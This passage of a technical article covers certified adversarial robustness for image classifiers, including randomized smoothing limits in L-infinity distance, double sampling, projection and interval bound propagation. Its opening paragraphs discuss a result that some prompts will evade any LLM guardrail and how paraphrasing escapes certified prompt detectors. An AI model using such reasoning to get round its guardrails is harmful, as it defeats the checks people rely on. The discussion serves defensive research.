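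So every checker leaves some true statement about forbidden prompts unverified. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow directly, because the unverified statement is about a prompt's complexity, not its harmfulness. The conclusion must also assume that the guardrail accepts legitimate prompts, since a guardrail that blocks every prompt lets no harmful one through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes that requirement in a related result about programs, which is that no algorithm can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one.

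The proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for such prompts themselves, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

All of this is consistent with the certificates of Chen and colleagues, which cover a limited number of changes to a prompt that the detector already flags. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker can replace up to two tokens of a 100-token prompt in about $10^{13}$ ways, but can type about $10^{470}$ different prompts of that length. An attacker who paraphrases a harmful request can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning, which takes the prompt far outside a radius of two.

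## Small changes to every pixel

The most common attacks in research on image classifiers change every pixel value slightly, so they are small in L-infinity distance. Gaussian noise can hide such a change, but deleting pixels cannot. However, Gaussian certificates are for L2 distance, and converting them to L-infinity weakens them more for larger images.

If an attacker changes each of $d$ numbers by at most $a$, the L2 size of the change is at most $a\sqrt{d}$, and it reaches that value when every number changes by exactly $a$. An L2 radius of $R$ therefore covers every L-infinity change up to

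$$a = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. An L2 radius of 1 therefore covers changes of up to 0.66/255 in every pixel value, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A common benchmark allows changes of up to four steps, or 4/255, which requires an L2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote certifies that radius only if $\sigma$ is at least 1.6.

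The table converts the ImageNet results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, which come from 100 photographs.

| L2 radius | Change allowed to every pixel value | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 56% |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 29% |

The loss is smaller for CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 and an L2 radius of 1 covers 4.6/255.

### Three limits from 2020

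Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other distances. In 2020, three papers showed that for L-infinity, changing the noise distribution cannot help much if the proof uses only vote shares. Their results cover different kinds of noise and place different requirements on it.

The $L_p$ distance is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of the absolute changes. L2 is the case $p = 2$, and L-infinity is the limit as $p$ grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each of the $d$ coordinates from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $p$ above 2, it proves that if $\sigma$ and the vote shares stay the same, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as $d^{1/p - 1/2}$, which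 is $1/\sqrt{d}$ for L-infinity.

The proof constructs a base classifier that is easy to attack. For L-infinity and two classes, it goes as follows.

1. Let $S$ be the sum of the noise over all $d$ coordinates. Its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because independent noise partly cancels.
2. Let $f$ add up all the values in the noisy image. It returns A if the total exceeds the total of $x$ by at most $s$, and B otherwise. Choose $s$ so that the vote share of A at $x$ is $p_A$.
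3. An attacker who adds $a$ to every coordinate raises the total by $ad$. Since the noise is symmetric, B takes the lead once $ad$ exceeds $s$.
4. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. Here it gives $1 - p_A \le \sigma^2 d / 2s^2$, so $s$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{2(1-p_A)}$.
5. Dividing by $d$ shows that no proof based on $p_A$ alone can certify an L-infinity radius above

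$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p_A)\,d}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99 percent of the votes, this limit is 2.3/255 for a full-size photograph. Gaussian noise achieves 0.76/255, so other noise of this kind could at most triple the radius.

The noise in different pixels partly cancels when the values are summed, but an attacker can push every pixel the same way. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise in the total of all 150,528 values has a standard deviation of about 194. Raising each value by 4/255 raises the total by about 2,361, or twelve standard deviations.

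Some noise does much worse than Gaussian noise. For uniform noise between $-b$ and $b$, Kumar and colleagues proved that the L-infinity radius is at most $2b/d$, a limit that shrinks faster than the Gaussian one as images grow. They also found on CIFAR-10 that, at a fixed $\sigma$, the shape of the noise barely affects how often the base classifier is right, so other shapes add little accuracy to make up for a smaller radius.

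Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence and allowed any noise distribution. They required that every lead above $\delta$ be safe against L-infinity changes of size $a$, for every base classifier. The average squared noise per coordinate must then be at least

$$\frac{a^2 d\,(1-\delta)}{800\,\delta^2}.$$

They also proved that the variance must grow in proportion to $d$ in at least 99 percent of the coordinates, so the noise cannot be concentrated in a few unimportant pixels. The attacker can move the image by $a\sqrt{d}$ in at least $d/2$ mutually perpendicular directions, and the noise must be spread widely enough in each of them to hide the move.

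These bounds describe how the required noise grows with $d$, but their constants are loose. For changes of 4/255 to a full-size photograph and $\delta = 0.5$, the formula gives a minimum typical noise of only about 0.30 per pixel value, while Gaussian noise needs $\sigma \approx 9.0$ for the same guarantee.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* covers the widest range of smoothing schemes, including noise that varies with the input. Its theorem limits the radius that can be certified using only the probability of the correct class. It applies to schemes that keep distant inputs distinguishable, which is necessary for accuracy. Robustness also requires the corrupted copies of nearby inputs to have overlapping distributions. The proof uses a classical geometric quantity called the cotype to show that a scheme can meet both requirements for L-infinity only if the certified radius shrinks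 at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The same theorem rules out L2 radii that grow with $d$.

According to the same paper, cube-shaped noise is best for L1 distance, while spherically symmetric noise, such as Gaussian noise, works better for L-infinity. This may be surprising, because the set of changes allowed in an L-infinity attack is a cube.

### More noise for larger images

All three results allow one way to keep the L-infinity radius from shrinking as the image grows, which is to increase the noise. If $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ and the vote shares stay the same, the radius does not shrink. Blum and colleagues object that pixel values have a fixed range, so the noise would eventually drown out the image.

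Cohen and colleagues reply to this objection with their argument about larger images. At twice the resolution, their block-averaging classifier has twice the L2 radius, and $\sqrt{d}$ doubles too, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. Large shapes can remain recognizable even when noise obscures every pixel.

This reply does not contradict the theorem in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, because such noise violates the theorem's accuracy condition. The condition requires that any two inputs at L-infinity distance 1 or more remain distinguishable after smoothing. The paper calls this condition very mild, but it applies even to two photographs that differ only in one pixel value, 0 in one and 1 in the other. A useful image classifier does not need to tell them apart.

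In practice, networks have achieved only part of the gain expected from the argument. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.5, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 2.3/255. Covering the same change in a full-size photograph requires a radius of 3.5, but even at a radius of 3.0 they certified only 29 percent of ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, which probably explains some of the gap.

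### Measuring the base classifier again

Another approach is to use more information about $f$. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the limits come from basing the proof on a single probability, not from smoothing itself. Its method keeps the noise that defines $g$, so $g$ and its accuracy are unchanged, but also measures how $f$ responds to other noise distributions. These measurements rule out many of the base classifiers that the proof would otherwise have to cover.

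A second measurement with a different $\sigma$ can rule out classifiers that are consistent with the first. In the one-dimensional example, the provable radius at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$ was only 0.50, because a classifier with a single boundary at 1.5 gives B the same expected score as $f$, 0.159. At the same point with $\sigma = 0.25$, $f$ gives B an expected score of 0.311, but the classifier with the boundary at 1.5 would give only 0.023, so the second measurement rules it out.

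The two measurements rule out every classifier except $f$. Of all regions that contain 15.9 percent of the wide noise, the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 contains the most narrow noise, because narrow noise is relatively most common near the centre. It contains exactly the 31.1 percent measured. The certified radius therefore rises from 0.50 to unlimited. Shares estimated from samples would not rule out every other classifier, so the radius would be smaller.

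Ettedgui and colleagues show that a single measurement can give a much worse lower limit in high dimensions. In one of their examples, the wrong class occupies an extremely thin cone. The true score of the correct class stays near 1 after any small attack, but the lower limit from one measurement with uniform noise falls to 0 as $d$ grows.

They also looked for signs of this gap in networks trained on CIFAR-10. If the share of the correct class rises when the noise spreads over a slightly larger ball, a proof based on one measurement cannot be the best possible. This happened for nearly half of the correctly classified images, though the test does not measure the size of the gap.

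With enough noise distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the true robustness of $g$. The proof divides the space into small cubes and measures $f$ on each. Even two divisions per coordinate would give about $10^{925}$ cubes for a CIFAR-10 image. Ettedgui and colleagues show that prior knowledge of the decision boundary can greatly reduce the number of measurements. However, their theory concerns L2 attacks and does not give a practical L-infinity certificate.

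### Double sampling

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a practical method in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* by also measuring the share of the correct class under a second noise distribution. The smoothing noise is a variant of Gaussian noise with more of its probability near the centre. On ImageNet, the second distribution is the same noise restricted to a ball around the input. The program estimates both shares and finds the largest radius that is safe for every base classifier with those shares.

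Suppose $f$ is right essentially everywhere inside a ball that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues prove that for large enough $d$, the certified L2 radius is then at least

$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

Dividing the L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ gives an L-infinity radius of $0.02\,\sigma$, whatever the size of the image. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that is about 2.6/255. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing provably cannot make the L2 radius grow with $\sqrt{d}$ from the same assumption, so the smoothing noise has to change.

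Sampling removes most of this advantage. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the classifier could still be wrong on about 0.007 percent of the noise inside the ball, and the proof has to assume those errors fall where they do the most damage. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that allowing for these errors quickly suppressed the growth with $d$. Taking more samples increased the radius.

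Of these replies, double sampling has the best evidence of larger radii on real images. Li and colleagues report consistently larger L2 radii than the standard proof gives on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 copies. Dividing these radii by $\sqrt{d}$ carries the improvement over to L-infinity, but the improvement is much smaller than the growth in the theorem. According to the same paper, earlier methods that measured the gradient of the smoothed score needed many samples and gave only marginal gains.

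### Projection to fewer dimensions

Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, keep only the directions in which the training images vary most, called principal components. If the columns of $U$ are $p$ such directions, the method replaces $x$ with the $p$ numbers $U^{\mathsf T}x$, adds Gaussian noise to these, reconstructs an image and classifies it. A radius of $R$ in the smaller space certifies every change $v$ for which

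$$\lVert U^{\mathsf T} v \rVert_2 \le R.$$

A change at right angles to all the chosen directions disappears in the projection, so the certificate covers it however large it is.

On CIFAR-10, they kept 450 of the 3,072 dimensions. Standard accuracy fell from 87.8 to 85.8 percent, while the median volume of the certified region rose from $10^{-4377}$ to at least $10^{-3175}$. Volume in 3,072 dimensions is extremely sensitive to length, so a ball would gain the same 1,202 orders of magnitude if its radius grew by a factor of only about 2.5.

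The L-infinity radius may grow by even less than that. The projection shrinks the length of a random pattern of changes of size $a$ from $a\sqrt{3072}$ to about $a\sqrt{450}$, a factor of 2.6. But an attacker can choose a pattern that shrinks much less, such as brightening the whole image. The main components should preserve that change almost completely, because photographs differ a lot in overall brightness. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the radii in the smaller space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the worst-case L-infinity guarantee probably barely changes.

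The projection still removes a real weakness. On an ordinary network, attacks restricted to the discarded directions succeeded about as often as unrestricted attacks when they were allowed to change each pixel about four times as much. Pfrommer and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet because their computation of the certified volume needed too much memory.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also lowers the dimension, but its method is unrelated to that of Sun and colleagues. The paper cites a limit on the L2 radius with a factor of $5/\sqrt{d}$ and concludes that the radius shrinks as $d$ grows. This does not follow for Gaussian noise. The other factor in the limit is the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the limit stays near $5\sigma$.

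Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, reviewed the replies published by then. They found much theory about the problem but little work that solved it, and noted that double sampling adds computation.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Discarding noisy copies on which the network is unsure can also raise the vote share. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) showed that this can make the usual certificate false. Suppose a program discards nine out of ten copies and class A wins 90 percent of the rest. Only 9 percent of all the copies are then votes for A, and the Gaussian lemma limits how much that 9 percent can change, not the 90 percent. An attacker who moves the input can also change the share of copies that the program keeps.

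In one of their examples, the input is a single number and $\sigma = 1$. The program keeps a noisy copy only if it is below −1, where $f$ returns A, or above 1, where $f$ returns B. At $x = -0.1$, A gets 57.6 percent of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. If the formula uses shares of all copies, including the discarded ones, it gives exactly 0.1.

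They checked a published image classifier that discards copies with a top score of 0.9 or less. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, the faulty calculation reported a certified accuracy of 60.07 percent. The corrected method certified 32.02 percent, and ordinary smoothing without discarding certified 39.17 percent. They attacked 128 images and confirmed that the predictions for 12 of them changed inside the claimed radius.

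The usual formula remains valid if the kept copies form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For some other regions, Khilji and colleagues prove larger radii than the corrected formula gives. With a filter that keeps one such region, they certified 381 of 2,000 images at radius 0.5, compared with none using the corrected formula and 529 using ordinary smoothing. They warn against one shortcut to larger radii, but their image certificates are for L2 distance and so do not remove the L-infinity limit.

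### Deterministic certified training

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, can give L-infinity certificates without smoothing. It starts with the lowest and highest value that an attacker can give each pixel and calculates a range for every value the network computes. For example, if $u$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2u - v$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class. In an ordinary network, these ranges soon become too wide to be useful, so certified training includes them in the loss.

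Such certificates are deterministic, so they have no failure probability from sampling. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for critical security uses because up to about 0.1 percent of its certificates may be false, and that reducing this rate takes many more noisy copies. The second point is overstated, since a much lower failure probability reduces the certified radius only slightly at the same number of copies. A stronger objection is that smoothing requires thousands of network runs per image.

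The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The deterministic figures come from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The smoothing figures are converted L2 results from Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 and Sun and colleagues at radius 1.75.

| Change to every pixel value | L2 radius needed | Smoothing | Deterministic training |
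|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 8.8% | 35.3% |

At 2/255, the two approaches perform about equally well, but the smoothed classifier uses a much larger network, and Sun and colleagues got results about six points lower when they repeated a similar experiment. At 8/255, deterministic training does much better than this smoothed classifier, although other training methods can improve smoothing's results at large radii. SmoothAdv, for example, certified 38.3 percent at an L2 radius of 1.0, which covers L-infinity changes of up to 4.6/255. The best deterministic figure at 8/255 is probably also above 35.3 percent, because *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks with a limited Lipschitz constant as the clear leaders at that size, and the table does not include an L-infinity certificate for one.

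Deterministic training lowers clean accuracy too. The network with 62.7 percent certified accuracy classified 79.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the IBP network with 35.3 percent certified accuracy classified 48.9 percent correctly. Under attack, the two networks were 65.9 and 35.4 percent accurate, so better proofs could raise their certified accuracy by at most 3.2 and 0.1 points, respectively.

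Researchers still test deterministic training mainly on small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, it allows each value to change by only 1/255. Changing every value by that much has an L2 size of 0.43, compared with 6.1 for changing every value in a full-size photograph by 4/255.
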